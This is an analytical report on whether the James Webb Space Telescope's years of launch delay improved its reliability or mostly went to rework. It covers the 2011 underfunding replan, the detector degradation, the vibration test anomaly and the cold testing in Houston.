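# Whether the James Webb Space Telescope's decade of delay bought reliability or only rework

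## The telescope, its launch dates and what delay can buy

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) is an infrared observatory that NASA built with the European and Canadian space agencies and stationed about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Its main mirror is 6.5 metres across, compared with 2.4 metres for its predecessor, the Hubble Space Telescope. Astronomers use it to look for the first galaxies, watch stars form behind clouds of dust and study planets around other stars. An Ariane 5 rocket launched it from French Guiana on 25 December 2021. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (Gardner, Mather and colleagues, 2023) puts NASA's costs up to launch at $8.8 billion and the number of people who worked on the telescope at 20,000.

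The James Webb Space Telescope launched years after June 2014, the date NASA set in April 2009 when it approved the project for development with a fixed schedule and budget. In the two weeks after launch, the telescope unfolded itself in space with almost nothing going wrong. That success doesn't show that the extra time made it more reliable, because different causes of delay have very different effects on the odds that the hardware works. A project can lose a year because money ran short, because somebody damaged a part and had to replace it, or because an engineer asked for a test that nobody had planned.

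### Why it had to unfold, and why nobody could repair it

Warm objects glow in the infrared. Hubble is at room temperature, so at wavelengths beyond 1.7 micrometres its own infrared light would drown out a faint galaxy. JWST's mirrors have to stay below about 55 kelvin (roughly −218 °C). The designers saw only one workable way to keep such a large mirror that cold, which was to shade the telescope from the Sun and leave it open to cold space.

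That ruled out an orbit close to the Earth, which is also a large, warm object. Bely, Illingworth and colleagues (2025) recall in *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope architecture* that a low orbit within reach of the Space Shuttle did not suit a cold, stable telescope. In February 1996, two of the designers settled on the second Lagrange point (L2), which is on the far side of the Earth from the Sun. A spacecraft there can keep pace with the Earth using only small corrections. From L2, the Sun, Earth and Moon all lie in roughly the same direction, so one shield can block all three.

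The telescope was so hard to launch because of its shield. Menzel, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope*, give the shield's size as about 15 metres by 21, the area of a tennis court, while the nose cones of the largest available rockets were about 5 metres wide. So the engineers folded the whole observatory for launch, and it opened on the way out in 50 major deployments. Bely and colleagues knew they were accepting the risk of a failed deployment, which a telescope launched fully assembled avoids.

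Webb also could not count on astronauts to repair it. Hubble reached orbit in 1990 with a flaw in its optics, and Shuttle astronauts corrected it in 1993. L2 is about four times as far away as the Moon, and no crewed spacecraft goes there. Greg Robinson, who directed the Webb programme, said in a NASA video that nobody could be sent to fix the telescope at that distance. Space.com covered the video in October 2021 in *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope will face '29 days on the edge'*.

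Engineers normally test a satellite in a chamber that reproduces the cold and vacuum of space, but the assembled JWST was so large that unfolding it in such a chamber was nearly impossible, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The project instead tested components in flight-like conditions, unfolded the larger assemblies at room temperature, and used computer models to combine the results. Menzel, Davis and colleagues (2023) write in *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* that the project relied on modelling more than any earlier NASA astrophysics mission, and had no flight data from a similar spacecraft to check the models against.

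NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland managed the work. The prime contractor, Northrop Grumman, built the telescope structure, the sunshield and the spacecraft that powers and steers them, with Ball Aerospace as its main subcontractor for the optics. The European Space Agency supplied the rocket and one of the four science instruments, and the Canadian Space Agency supplied another and the sensor that keeps the telescope pointed. The University of Arizona led the near-infrared camera, and a European consortium shared the mid-infrared instrument with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Most of the late trouble arose in the parts that Northrop Grumman was building and joining.

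### Counting the single-point failures

A single-point failure is an item with no backup whose failure could end or cripple the mission. Spacecraft designers usually avoid them by fitting two of anything important. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), who worked on the telescope's reliability at NASA and Northrop Grumman, explain in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* why this was often not possible here. The mirror assembly has several ways of working around a dead motor, but the sunshield's folding machinery could not take duplicates. The sunshield's five thin layers travelled to space held down by 107 pins, all of which had to release. To free each pin, an electric current had to break a fuse wire, which let a nut split open, and a spring then pushed the pin out of the membrane.

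Sources differ on the number of such items. Tom Young, who chaired the independent board that reviewed the project in 2018, gave about 307 that July in *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2018). GAO's 2021 report gives "more than 300". Kalia and colleagues give 344, as did Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, quoted shortly before launch in Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021). Robinson, in the video, rounded to 300.

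The figures are mostly consistent. Young was speaking of the spacecraft and sunshield deployments, while the mechanisms that Kalia and colleagues describe also include those of the telescope itself. Engineers also reviewed the analysis of possible failures in 2019, a year after Young testified. The wider scope or the later review could account for the extra 37 items, though neither source explains the difference. GAO's phrase is vague enough to cover both counts. The comparison with Mars is less certain. Young compared his 307 with 75 for the 2012 landing of the Mars Science Laboratory, a ratio of about four. Zurbuchen said JWST's total was three times that of a Mars landing, which implies about 115 for Mars. People evidently count these items differently, so it is safer to say that JWST had several times as many as a Mars landing than to quote a ratio.

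The number of items matters because small chances of failure add up. If each of 344 items works with probability 0.999 and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.999 to the power of 344, or about 71 percent. If each works with probability 0.9999, the chance rises to about 97 percent. Kalia and colleagues put the reliability of the release actuators, the devices that let go of folded parts, at roughly 0.9994 to 0.9996 each, on conservative assumptions. There were 178 of them, so the chance that every one fired would be about 90 to 93 percent, again assuming independence. That assumption is generous, since one bad batch or procedure can spoil many devices together. Still, time could make a machine like JWST more reliable if engineers spent months reducing the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand for many items.

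### The dates NASA promised

Three project management terms recur in discussions of the delay. Integration and test is the phase in which finished parts are joined and the assembled system is tested. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) warned that projects commonly find their problems in this phase and that schedules tend to slip there. JWST had five integration and test campaigns, which had taken about ten years by 2021. Schedule reserve is time set aside for unforeseen problems. A replan is a formal reset of a project's launch date and cost, and JWST had replans in 2011 and 2018. Federal law requires NASA to report to Congress when it expects a major milestone to slip by six months or development costs to grow by 15 percent.

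The launch date moved more often than that. The table counts each slip from June 2014, the date in the 2009 baseline.

| When NASA gave the date | Launch date | Months after June 2014 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2007 or 2008 (inferred) | – | GAO, 2012 |
| March 2005 | 2013 | – | GAO, 2012 |
| April 2009 | June 2014 | 0 | GAO, 2012 |
| 2011 | October 2018 | 52 | GAO, 2012 |
| September 2017 | Spring 2019 | 57 to 60 | NASA announcement |
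| March 2018 | May 2020 | 71 | NASA announcement |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | 81 | Young |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | 88 | GAO, 2021 |
| Actual launch | 25 December 2021 | 90 | Gardner and colleagues |

The date in the first row is inferred, because GAO's 2012 report does not directly state the launch date projected in 1999. The report describes October 2018 as more than a decade later than that projection, and gives a range of 2007 to 2011 for the launch dates NASA announced before it approved the project for development. Only 2007 and most of 2008 fit both statements.

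Whether JWST was "a decade" late depends on which planned date the count starts from. The slip is 13 or 14 years from the 1999 projection and a little over three years from the 2011 replan. From the 2009 baseline it is 88 months to the October 2021 date and 90 months, or seven and a half years, to the launch itself. The slip from 1999 is the least informative, because it mostly shows how optimistic the original estimate was. The plan then was for a mirror 8 metres across, which Goddard cut to 6.5 metres in 2001 because the budget could not cover the larger one. According to Gardner and colleagues, two industry teams had reported in 1996 that they could meet a target of half a billion dollars, and hardly anyone outside the study believed it. By 2009 NASA had a design and a formal commitment, so the 90-month slip from that baseline is the one worth examining.

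NASA also estimated its chances of meeting some of its launch dates, with poor results. A joint confidence level is NASA's estimate of the probability that a project meets both its cost and its launch date, and for the 2011 plan NASA reported 66 percent. In March 2018 it had to tell Congress that JWST would probably exceed the plan's $8 billion cost cap, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted. That July a NASA slide deck, Smith (2018), gave the new date of March 2021 a confidence of 80 percent. This was not a joint figure, since the project had skipped the joint analysis in its second replan. GAO pressed for one, and when NASA finished it in October 2019, the joint confidence level for March 2021 was 12 percent. New technical trouble in the meantime explains part of that fall, but a schedule with 80 percent confidence should have had room for a good deal of trouble.

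NASA's launch forecasts became more accurate as the launch approached. In April 2009 NASA expected to need 62 more months and needed 152. In June 2018 it expected 33 and needed 42, and in July 2020 it expected 15 and needed 17. The forecasts improved partly because less work remained.

### Four uses of time

The time added by a launch delay can be used in four ways. This classification is the report's own, and neither NASA nor GAO divides the months this way.

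Waiting is delay in which work is postponed, usually for lack of money. NASA's 2005 decision to move the launch to 2013 is a clear example. GAO traced one year of that delay to a late decision on using the European rocket and another ten months to budget limits in 2006 and 2007. Nobody used the time for extra repairs or checks. Waiting can still reveal a fault by chance, as when the project discovered around 2010 that its infrared detectors were degrading in storage.

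Rework returns hardware to the state it should already have been in. After a noise test in 2018, inspectors found that hardware had come loose from the sunshield's covers. The repair added about five months to the schedule and gave the project, at best, the sunshield it thought it had before the test.

Added verification means tests, inspections or audits that were not in the earlier plan. In 2020, for example, the project ran an additional vibration test on the assembled observatory to reduce risk further.

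Schedule reserve is harder to classify. The 2018 replan included 9.6 months of it, where Goddard's own rules would have suggested about five. Adding reserve to the plan immediately pushes back the launch date, but it does nothing for the telescope until the project uses it, and then it becomes one of the other three. It can, however, remove the temptation to skip a repair or a test because the calendar is full.

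Real episodes combine rework, improvement and waiting. In January 2021 the project used about 24 days of schedule reserve on the sunshield. Some of that time went to mending small tears, which is rework. Some went to patching places that were likely to wear, which left the shield stronger than before, and some made up for time lost to the pandemic, which is waiting. GAO gives only the total, and outsiders can't reliably divide it among the three.

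To get further than labels, four questions are worth asking of every episode:

1. Who introduced the fault?
2. What found it?
3. Would it have harmed the mission if it had flown?
4. Did the time do more than restore the earlier state?

The first question avoids crediting the delay with fixing problems it caused. If a technician damages a part during the extra years, finding the damage is good, but a telescope launched on time would never have had it. The second question separates faults that the existing plan would have caught anyway from those found only because somebody added a check. This distinction matters most for what Young called embedded problems, faults built into the hardware that nobody notices until a major test many months later, or until the spacecraft is in space.

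The third question is the hardest because nobody flies the faulty version to find out, though engineers can sometimes answer it anyway. The project discovered that 501 bolts already on the observatory did not meet specifications. It audited them and ran strength tests, which showed that they did not need to be replaced. This work added verification but prevented no failure, though nobody could have known that before the tests.

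The fourth question identifies repairs that also improved the hardware. When a release actuator failed in a test, for example, the project redesigned the device with a thicker restraining wire instead of simply replacing it. The strongest case for delay would be a fault that was in the hardware from early on, that the plan at the time would have missed, and that would have led to the loss of the telescope if left uncorrected.

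## The four-year slip of 2011: underfunding and deferred work

In 2011 NASA moved the launch from June 2014 to October 2018, a slip of 52 months that made up more than half of the 90-month delay. The move was forced by years of putting off work because money was short when the project most needed it, not by an accident or failed test.

In April 2006 an independent review team judged the telescope technically sound but worried about its cost reserve, the money set aside for unforeseen problems. According to GAO, the reserve was about 19 percent, and the team thought a project this complex needed 25 to 30 percent, available sooner. The team also doubted that NASA could launch in 2013 on the expected budget. NASA added reserves and set a launch date of June 2014. By mid-2010 that date was also in doubt, and Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, asked for an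 outside review.

NASA gave the job to seven people under John Casani, who had managed the Voyager, Galileo and Cassini missions. They published their findings after about two months in NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010). The panel blamed the delays and rising costs on budgeting and programme management, and called the technical work "commendable and often excellent".

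### A budget with no chance

The panel traced the trouble to July 2008, when NASA reviewed the project's budget before committing to build the telescope. The project had not priced its work piece by piece since 2002, when it hired Northrop Grumman. The budget it brought to the review largely repeated the President's request from earlier that year and left out known problems that the project had not yet written into its plans. An independent estimate by NASA's own cost-estimating office was $640 million above the funding that NASA later approved. Managers believed they had a 70 percent chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion, but the panel concluded that they had no chance.

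The timing of the funding made this worse. The table shows the budget the project presented in 2008, the funding NASA approved, and the difference, which was the reserve.

| Fiscal year | Project's budget ($ million) | Approved funding ($ million) | Reserve as share of project's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 376 | 439 | 17% |
| 2010 | 313 | 429 | 37% |
| 2011 | 191 | 365 | 91% |
| 2012 | 156 | 304 | 95% |
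| 2013 | 135 | 260 | 93% |

Goddard's rule was a reserve of at least 25 percent every year. The reserves for the later years looked generous only because the project had assumed that its costs would fall by almost two-thirds in four years, just as it moved from design to construction, when spending on space projects normally keeps rising. The panel recalculated the budget with the known problems and a 25 percent reserve included, and found shortfalls of $123 million in 2008, $57 million in 2009 and $34 million in 2010. The project was therefore short of money when it needed it, and the large reserves after 2010 mostly made up for a bad estimate.

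A project in that position can stay within its annual budget by postponing work. Before 2008 this was close to official practice. The project planned work for every available dollar, kept little in reserve, and pushed lower-priority jobs into the next year when problems arose. The panel thought this tolerable while engineers were still inventing the technology, because nobody could yet say what the telescope would cost. The practice was poorly suited to meeting a fixed launch date, but the project continued it.

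Postponed work costs more because other work depends on it. If one team finishes a part a year late, the teams that need it must wait, or work around the gap and redo some of their work later. The project was spending more than a million dollars a day, much of it on staff who had to be paid whether or not they had the parts they needed. The panel's rule of thumb was that deferring a task doubles or triples its cost. In 2008 the project pushed $50 million to $70 million of work into 2009, which at that rate would have cost $100 million to $210 million to finish. The added cost then used up the following year's reserve, so the next unexpected problem led to another deferral.

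Headquarters did see warning signs. The project's reports rated cost "red", the worst grade, in seven of the nine quarters after the 2008 review. Senior managers took this to mean that Northrop Grumman was overspending, but the panel found that Goddard's own share of the work had overrun by about the same percentage. The managers added money a little at a time, and problems that had come due in the meantime used up each addition.

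The deferrals affected some parts more than others. NASA spent more than $1.5 billion over six years proving the riskiest technologies before it committed to building the telescope, which the panel praised as a lesson learned from Hubble. But it repeatedly deferred work on the spacecraft. By late 2010 the spacecraft's detailed design review was still months away, and the panel expected its designers to have to deal with whatever heat, vibration and fitting problems remained from the other parts.

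### The 2011 replan

The panel thought the telescope could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, at a total cost of about $6.5 billion, if the project received roughly $250 million extra in each of 2011 and 2012. If NASA instead capped the project's annual funding, its managers expected to launch in 2017 or 2018, or later, at a much higher cost.

NASA accepted the panel's recommendations and began a new estimate. In November 2010, Administrator Charles Bolden announced a reorganisation, which Banks (2010) described as sweeping in *Hubble successor hit by budget setback*. NASA took the telescope out of the astrophysics division, where it had used about 40 percent of the budget, and made it a separate programme under the agency's associate administrator. Systems engineering, the job of making all the parts work together, also moved from Northrop Grumman to Goddard.

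The new plan of September 2011 put the total cost, including five years of operations, at $8.835 billion, up 78 percent from the 2009 baseline. It set the launch for October 2018, with 13 months of schedule reserve. The House Appropriations Committee had recommended cancelling the telescope, but Congress kept it that November and capped the cost of designing and building it at $8 billion.

The panel's estimate allows a rough split of the 52 months. The first 15, from June 2014 to September 2015, were already lost when the panel reported, mostly to deferred work. The other 37 are harder to attribute. October 2018 is close to the date the project's managers had predicted under capped funding, so much of that time was probably spent waiting for money. Some was the new reserve, and some came from a more realistic schedule for a job the panel thought could easily run a year over.

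Very little of the slip came from a wish to test more. A separate team had reviewed the test programme in August 2010 and proposed shortening it, cutting the cold test in Houston from 167 days to 90 and the tests at Goddard from 14 months to 10. The team accepted a slightly less exact prediction of the telescope's performance because it wanted to find serious faults early enough to fix them and run a second cold test. The panel endorsed the proposal.

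The project spent most of the new time building. NASA did not approve the spacecraft's detailed design until January 2014, five months before the launch date in the 2009 plan. By December 2014, GAO reported, the project had used three of its 14 months of schedule reserve in little more than a year (it had gained an extra month by speeding up some work). The October 2013 government shutdown used some of that time. Nearly two months went to a large panel in the sunshield's support structure, which Northrop Grumman had to remake because the panel had absorbed moisture during manufacture and was too weak. The cooler for the mid-infrared instrument had become the slowest part of the project, and its cost had risen more than 150 percent since the replan.

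Almost 70 percent of the reserve money spent after the replan went to problems that the project's budget system had not predicted. Under the old plan, each of these problems would probably have pushed other work into the following year. But in January 2014 GAO warned that thin reserves for the next two years could lead the project to defer work again.

### Detectors that decayed on the shelf

The strongest argument that the 52-month delay improved reliability is the replacement of the near-infrared detectors, the chips that turn faint light into a signal. Three of the four science instruments and the guidance sensor used them. Teledyne Imaging Sensors made them all in 2007 and 2008, and they had to survive several years at room temperature before launch and at least five and a half years in space.

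In December 2010 a team at the University of Arizona retested a detector for the near-infrared camera and found that about 2 percent of its pixels registered a signal in complete darkness. That was four times as many as in 2008, according to Physics Today's *James Webb Space Telescope suffers pixel problem* (2011). NASA's limit for the end of the mission was 5 percent. Other instrument teams were finding the same problem, and NASA convened a failure review board.

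NASA's *Detector Degradation Failure Review Board (DD-FRB) Executive Summary* (2011) attributes the degradation to a badly designed barrier layer in the detectors. A tiny bump of indium connects each pixel to the electronics that read it, and the barrier is supposed to keep the indium away from the gold contact underneath. Indium leaked through and reacted with the gold to form a compound that swells, and the swelling probably damaged the light-sensitive material and let more indium in. Engineers cut open one degraded detector and found the compound in all 15 pixels they examined, including some that still worked. Eight of the 11 longer-wavelength detectors they tested had degraded, as had two of the 13 shorter-wavelength detectors.

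Warmth sped up the damage. When engineers baked one detector at 50 °C for 12 hours, more of its pixels went bad. Two detectors of the vulnerable type showed no damage, but they had spent about a year less at room temperature than the others. The project therefore stored its spare detectors at very low temperatures to slow the decay, as *JWST near-infrared detector degradation* (2012) describes. Teledyne had already developed a better barrier design for another use, and detectors made with it met the telescope's requirements when measured. NASA then replaced the original detectors in the near-infrared spectrograph with what *The Near-Infrared Spectrograph (NIRSpec) on the James Webb Space Telescope I* (2022) calls a "superior improved set". GAO's December 2014 report lists new detectors for two instruments among the jobs due before the instruments' last cold test in mid-2015.

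The instrument teams found the detector fault in 2010 by repeating measurements they had made two years earlier. The official launch date was still June 2014, so the discovery did not depend on the replan. A telescope launched on that date might still have carried detectors known to be bad, because the schedule had no room to make, test and install new ones. More likely, the launch would have slipped anyway, but by much less than 52 months.

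Waiting also made the fault worse. If the bad pixels in the Arizona detector had kept increasing at a steady rate, they would have reached about 4 to 4.5 percent by June 2014 and 6 to 8 percent by October 2018. This is a rough calculation from two measurements of one detector, and the board warned that the decay was not necessarily steady. At that rate, the extra years on the ground would have turned a marginal detector into a clearly unacceptable one. A launch soon after manufacture, before anybody had repeated the measurements, could have carried the flaw into space, though the cold there would probably have slowed the decay.

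The detector flaw would have made faint galaxies harder to distinguish from noise, though it would not have disabled the telescope. This matters a great deal for the spectrograph, because detector noise limits how faint an object it can study. Replacing the detectors was rework to correct a design error, and it left the telescope with better parts than it had in 2008. The work needed perhaps one or two extra years, which the 2011 slip happened to provide.

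### Paying for the schedule

The replan also changed what Northrop Grumman earned fees for. In December 2013 NASA finished renegotiating the company's contract to fit the 2018 launch date. The two sides dropped a $56 million fee tied to the telescope's performance in orbit and moved the money into award fees, which NASA pays after periodically grading the company on cost, schedule, technical results and business management. That brought the available award fees to almost $250 million. NASA also added $6 million for finishing three milestones early, one of which was integrating and testing the spacecraft and sunshield by late September 2017.

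NASA and Northrop Grumman officials told GAO that the change gave NASA more freedom to put cost and schedule ahead of exceeding the technical requirements. This was a sensible response, because the 2010 panel had noted that cost control counted for only 12.5 percent of Northrop Grumman's total fee, so poor grades on cost barely hurt the company.

The worry is that the new fees reward what NASA can see on the ground, because a late delivery lowers the current period's grade and one of Young's embedded problems does not. Contractors do respond to these grades. For example, Northrop Grumman told GAO that it had changed how it communicated with NASA because of them.

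Still, the old fee was weaker protection than it sounds. It rewarded a telescope that performed better than required, so one that only met the requirements would presumably have earned nothing extra. The award fees still covered meeting the technical requirements, and NASA could revise all the earlier grades in a final evaluation at the end of the contract. GAO complained that the contract did not specify the criteria for that evaluation or say that it should count launch delays. Blaming any particular later mistake on the new fees would be guesswork.

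After it had already built the hardware, Northrop Grumman offered a much stronger commitment than the fee it had given up. At a House Science Committee hearing on later overruns, its chief executive, Wes Bush, said the company would put every fee it had earned or might still earn at risk until the telescope was working in orbit, Space.com reported in *Northrop CEO Offers to Link JWST Profit to Mission Success*.

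## The cold tests of the mirrors and instruments

The mirrors and the four instruments were ready for testing well before the spacecraft and sunshield. By late 2017 engineers had cooled them to their working temperatures, first separately and then joined together, and had shaken the joined assembly harder than they expected a rocket to shake it. But they had planned most of these tests before the launch date moved, so little of this testing can be credited to the delay.

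### Polishing mirrors for the cold

Materials shrink unevenly as they cool, so a mirror with the right shape at room temperature has a slightly wrong one at 40 kelvin. Engineers therefore polished the 18 segments of the main mirror in two rounds, according to *Optical Telescope Element Design, Development, and Performance* (2023) by McElwain, Feinberg and colleagues, who helped build the telescope. Contractors made each segment from beryllium, a light metal, cut away more than 92 percent of the material to leave a honeycomb, and polished the surface. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama then measured its shape warm and cold. The polishers removed the error that had appeared in the cold, leaving the segment slightly misshapen at room temperature so that it would have the right shape at its working temperature. After being coated in gold, each segment returned to Marshall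 for a final cold test.

This method works only if a mirror bends the same way every time it cools, and that requirement helped decide the material. A low-expansion glass had practical advantages, but in trials it bent unpredictably on cooling, so polishers couldn't have corrected for it.

By December 2012 the contractors had finished all 18 segments, which GAO described as the project's top technical risk. That was 18 months before the launch date in the 2009 plan, so the repolishing did not depend on the delay. In 2005 the project had also made polishing easier by dropping a requirement for sharp images at a wavelength of 1 micrometre, partly because it was worried about verifying the mirrors to that standard.

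### Three cold tests for the instruments

The instruments went through three cold tests at Goddard, mounted on the frame that would carry them in space. The tests ran around the clock for nearly 300 days in total. The first was a trial run to reduce risk, according to NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Integrated Science Instruments Module (ISIM) Cryo-Vacuum (CV) Test Campaign Summary*. It took place between August and November 2013, before the near-infrared camera and the near-infrared spectrograph were installed. ESA's *Summer 2014* (2015) reports that all four instruments took part in the second test, in the summer of 2014. The third covered the final flight configuration, and in March 2016 the project delivered the instruments to be joined to the telescope.

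The third test was partly a check on rework, because the project had planned to replace the decaying detectors beforehand and had to confirm that the new ones worked.

### The bang at Goddard

Engineers joined the instruments to the telescope in May 2016. They then tested whether the assembly could survive the vibration and noise of a launch by shaking it on a table and exposing it to intense sound.

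On 3 December 2016, the vibration test shut down automatically. NASA said the equipment cut out within a fraction of a second after sensors detected a stronger response than expected at one frequency, about a note below the lowest on a piano. McElwain and colleagues also report a loud bang. More than two weeks later, NASA still had no explanation, according to Spaceflight Now's *Engineers examine unexpected readings from JWST shake test* (2016). Engineers had shaken the telescope again, gently, and were comparing its response with data from before the shutdown.

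Accounts of the anomaly's cause differ. In April 2017 Eric Smith, who managed the programme at NASA Headquarters, blamed a latch that had not closed properly, SpaceNews reported. McElwain and colleagues give a more detailed explanation that fits his. Mechanisms hold the mirror's two side wings folded during launch, and engineers clamp their joints so tightly that the surfaces should never separate, but at one joint they did. The engineers found no damage and changed how they set and maintained the clamping force. Aerospace Testing International's *The James Webb Space Telescope's mirror section*, citing GAO, instead attributes the anomaly to the set-up of the test equipment, not to the flight hardware.

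The latch explanation is more convincing. The magazine describes a fault that would have affected image quality, which a shaking table does not measure. This better fits a problem in the later cold test, where stiff test mounts made the mirror flex, so the magazine has probably confused the two. If so, the loose joint was on the telescope itself, and people had tightened it incorrectly.

To look for hidden damage, engineers measured the mirror's shape before and after the tests. They also vibrated the structure with a small probe and recorded how it moved, since a crack or loosened joint would have changed its response. The measurements from before and after the tests matched.

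In the same test, the support for the secondary mirror, the smaller mirror that faces the main one, shook too hard at some frequencies, and so did the unit that holds the telescope's last two mirrors. This was a design weakness, because the large, light structure did little to damp vibration. Engineers reduced the shaking at those frequencies to protect the hardware, then fitted particle dampers, which absorb vibration through the movement of loose grains. The dampers worked in later tests and at launch. This is a better example of a test improving the telescope than the loose joint, because the repair went beyond the original design, although the test was already planned.

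The effect on the schedule is uncertain. NASA restarted the vibration test in January 2017, so the stoppage lasted less than two months, though the investigation may have held up other work. In April Smith still expected to launch in October 2018. GAO's February 2018 summary lists the anomaly among the technical problems that used up the project's remaining schedule reserve, but gives no separate figure for it.

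### Rehearsing with spare parts

The telescope then went to Chamber A at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, a vacuum chamber that NASA had used to test Apollo spacecraft and had spent years refitting. *Off-Nominal Planning for the Cryogenic Vacuum Test of the JWST Optical Telescope* describes the 2017 test there as probably the most complex NASA had performed for an uncrewed mission.

The engineers planned to hang the telescope face up on long rods inside a shroud cooled by helium. They would mount an interferometer above it to measure the shape of the mirrors by comparing light waves. Cameras on rotating arms would track the positions of the parts to about a tenth of a millimetre. Small lamps near the middle of the telescope would shine down into the instruments and also up at three flat mirrors, which would send the light back through the whole optical system. Kimble, Feinberg and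 colleagues (2018) write in *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) optical telescope element and integrated science instrument* that nobody could have made all this work at the first attempt.

The project therefore built a stand-in called the Pathfinder. It consisted of a non-flight centre section of the telescope's frame, two spare segments of the main mirror and the spare secondary mirror. The team ran three cold tests on it in Chamber A in 2015 and 2016. In the first two they tested the optical equipment, and in the third they rehearsed the slow cooling and warming. The unit with the last two mirrors had no spare, so the team used the flight unit in the second test and had to return it in time for the telescope's assembly.

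The rehearsals changed how the team ran the real test. During the second one, vibration in the chamber blurred the images that the team needed to align the secondary mirror. The team switched to a method that uses only the centres of spots of light, averaged over exposures long enough to smooth out the shaking. Without the Pathfinder, the engineers would have had to work this out with the flight telescope already in the chamber. McElwain and colleagues acknowledge that the programme was expensive, but it mostly ran while other engineers were assembling the telescope at Goddard, so it added more to the budget than to the schedule.

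The project also guarded against errors in its own measurements. Because a bad measurement had left Hubble with a misshapen mirror, the project required the equipment that verified JWST's optics to be independent of the equipment used to make them. It set up an Independent Optical Verification Team, which worked separately from the main group of analysts and repeated the most important calculations with its own software and often with a different method. McElwain and colleagues call the team's work critical, though their account does not mention a specific error that it caught. The team's main value may have been to make an undetected mistake less likely, which is hard to demonstrate when the results agree.

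### A hundred days in Chamber A

The team began pumping the air out of the chamber on 13 July 2017 and let it back in on 21 October. Only about 35 of the 100 days went to measurements at a steady cold temperature. Cooling took 32 days and warming took 20, because uneven temperatures could strain the structure and water could freeze onto the optics. To keep ice off the near-infrared instruments, heaters held them at 165 kelvin until the frame around them had fallen below 140 kelvin. Kan Yang, a NASA thermal engineer, counted more than 1,000 limits and constraints on the test.

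This test was the only chance before launch to run the guidance sensors together with the mirror that steadies the image. It also checked the alignment between the telescope's fixed optics and the instruments, an alignment that cannot be adjusted in space. The team completed all of the more than 30 optical tests it had planned.

Hurricane Harvey arrived just as the telescope reached its steady cold temperature. The storm dropped about 50 inches (1.3 metres) of rain on the Houston area, and for the first 36 hours nobody could get to or from the centre. The team had prepared for hurricanes, but an essential part of the helium cooling system had no backup generator. If the power had failed, the team would have had to let the telescope partly warm up and would have lost weeks. The power stayed on, and the test continued with only a brief interruption. As the storm approached, the team decided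 not to correct an unintended 0.45-millimetre shift in the main mirror's position, because it understood the cause and could allow for the shift in its analysis.

McElwain and colleagues write that the test met all its objectives "the first time without incident and without delays". The claim about objectives is credible, since Kimble and colleagues reported the same result in 2018, before anyone knew how the telescope would perform in orbit. But both accounts come from people who worked on the test, and "without incident" is generous. Besides the hurricane, the team had to deal with a main mirror that kept changing shape in unexpected ways, and they spent a good part of the cold period finding out why.

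One change was an oscillation over tens of minutes, which the team traced to heaters switching on and off in the instruments' electronics compartment. The heaters' effect reached the mirror because the compartment's test mounts were much stiffer than its flight mounts. Room-temperature tests after the chamber was opened confirmed this, and models of the flight mounts predicted only tiny movements.

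The other main change came from a real fault in the frill, a black plastic skirt around the main mirror that blocks stray light. Installers had left it with too little slack in places, so it tightened in the cold and pulled on the frame behind the mirror. When the team opened a shutter above the telescope and let in some warmth, the error in the mirror's focused light grew by about 360 nanometres over several hours. The error allowed for the whole observatory was less than 150. Temperatures change far less in space, and Kimble and colleagues expected the effect there to be about ten times smaller. Technicians restored the slack where they could.

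The team also saw individual mirror segments tilt suddenly, probably as the structure released stress from cooling. The team never fully explained these tilts but expected them to become rarer, and the telescope can correct them in orbit.

Earlier checks had missed two smaller problems. A bond holding a small mirror in the near-infrared camera was loose, and later analysis suggested that it had been loose since before the instruments' own cold tests and had gone unnoticed through both of the tests that included the camera. This was a mild example of Young's embedded problems, and a review board decided that the remaining bonds were strong enough to fly. Part of the frame behind the main mirror was also 22 kelvin warmer than the computer model predicted. Engineers found and corrected the errors in the model, which mattered because NASA relied heavily on models.

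None of these faults would have disabled the telescope. The frill would probably have made its images slightly less stable, and the planned test would have revealed the problem whenever it was run.

### Planned time and slippage

The table separates the time that the project had set aside for this work from the time it lost.

| Work | Time | Planned or slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Three cold tests of the instruments | Nearly 300 days | Planned |
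| Pathfinder tests | Three tests in 2015 and 2016 | Planned, mostly alongside assembly |
| Late assembly of the telescope | One month of reserve | Slippage |
| Interrupted vibration test | Less than two months | Slippage |
| Chamber A test | 100 days | Planned |

The month for late assembly comes from GAO's late 2016 report and was one of about three months of reserve that the whole project had used in the previous year. GAO attributed the launch's move from October 2018 to spring 2019 mainly to the spacecraft, which was taking longer to assemble than planned, so neither episode in the table explains that delay. The telescope had passed its cold test by October 2017, but engineers could not join it to the spacecraft and sunshield until the summer of 2019. It spent most of those 20 months waiting for them, though engineers did use the spacecraft's electronics to unfold the secondary mirror's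 support, which had not opened under its own power since the vibration test.

Any testing added by the delay would probably appear as changes to the test plan after August 2010, when the Test Assessment Team reported. The team's nine members included people from Ball Aerospace and the Space Telescope Science Institute, which both worked on JWST, so the team knew the project well but was not entirely independent of it. The *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Test Assessment Team (TAT) Final Report* (Casani, Dressler and colleagues, 2010) proposed a 90-day test in Houston, down from 167 days in the old plan. The test NASA eventually ran took 100 days.

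The other major changes to the test were older. The original plan had the telescope facing down on a steel tower weighing about 300 tonnes, to keep dust off the mirrors. Engineers turned it face up after deciding they could clean the mirrors instead, and McElwain and colleagues cite a 2008 paper for the new design. They also cite a 2010 paper on the Pathfinder, an idea that came from the Chandra X-ray telescope. Aerospace Testing International reported that Bill Ochs, the project manager, spoke of 15 years of planning for the cold test, which would mean planning began in about 2002.

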